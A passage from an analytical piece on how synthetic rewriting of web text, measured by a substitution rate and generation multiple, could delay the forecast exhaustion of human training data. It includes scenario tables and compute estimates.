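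A small rewriter seems to be enough. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 3-billion one, but no further improvement with a 70-billion one. The DatologyAI researchers saw little gain beyond 3 billion. With 8 billion parameters, rewriting 200 trillion tokens would take 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers therefore have enough compute to reach a high g long before the exhaustion date, but they can't reach a high s just by using more compute.

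### Three illustrative scenarios

Nobody has measured s at the scale of the forecast, so the following scenarios only illustrate how the extra term works. They use the inputs that produce the May 2028 date: an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, and datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024.

| Scenario | Synthetic tokens used | Date if developers use synthetic text once | Date if they repeat it like human text |
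| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No synthetic data | 0 | May 2028 | May 2028 |
| s = 0.5, g = 2 | 200 trillion | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| s = 1 up to g = 4, then no further gain | 400 trillion | May 2029 | March 2030 |
| s = 0.5, g unlimited | No limit | None | None |

In the second row, two rewrites of every usable page delay the date by four to ten months. In the third, synthetic tokens are as good as human ones up to a limit of four per human token, and worthless beyond it, which delays the date by one to two years. This would roughly describe a developer who successfully rewrites all the discarded web pages once and then has nothing left to rewrite.

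The delays are short because demand grows quickly, which is also why a larger human stock would postpone the date only a little. A five-year delay would require s × g to reach 78, even if developers could repeat synthetic text as often as human text. Slower growth in demand after 2030 would lengthen the delays.

In the last scenario, s stays at 0.5 however much text developers generate, so the two curves never cross. By mid-2030, datasets would need the equivalent of about 1,900 trillion human tokens. Developers could provide this with 3,200 trillion synthetic tokens, or 32 for every usable human token. Two years later, they would need more than 200 for each.

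Compute becomes the limit instead, because developers have to generate each of these tokens and then train on it. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 could use about 820 trillion tokens if human text were unlimited. The next table shows how many fresh human tokens, or their equivalent, the run could use if everything beyond the first 300 trillion were synthetic. The "expensive" column uses Epoch AI's estimate of the compute needed by a generator that reasons, and the "cheap" column assumes that generation takes no compute.

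| Substitution rate | Expensive generation (trillion tokens) | Cheap generation (trillion tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 650 | 820 |
| 0.5 | 530 | 660 |
| 0.1 | 370 | 430 |

The calculation keeps model size at one parameter for every 20 human-equivalent tokens. Developers could do slightly better by training a larger model on less synthetic text. Chai and Xiong found such a shift for repeated text, where the best ratio was 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 for fresh text.

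A constant substitution rate of 0.1, meaning that ten synthetic tokens are worth one human token, is enough to remove the exhaustion date from the forecast. At that rate, however, a developer with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would gain only the equivalent of 70 to 130 trillion human tokens. If the generator has to reason, about half of the compute used for the synthetic tokens goes into generating them rather than training on them.
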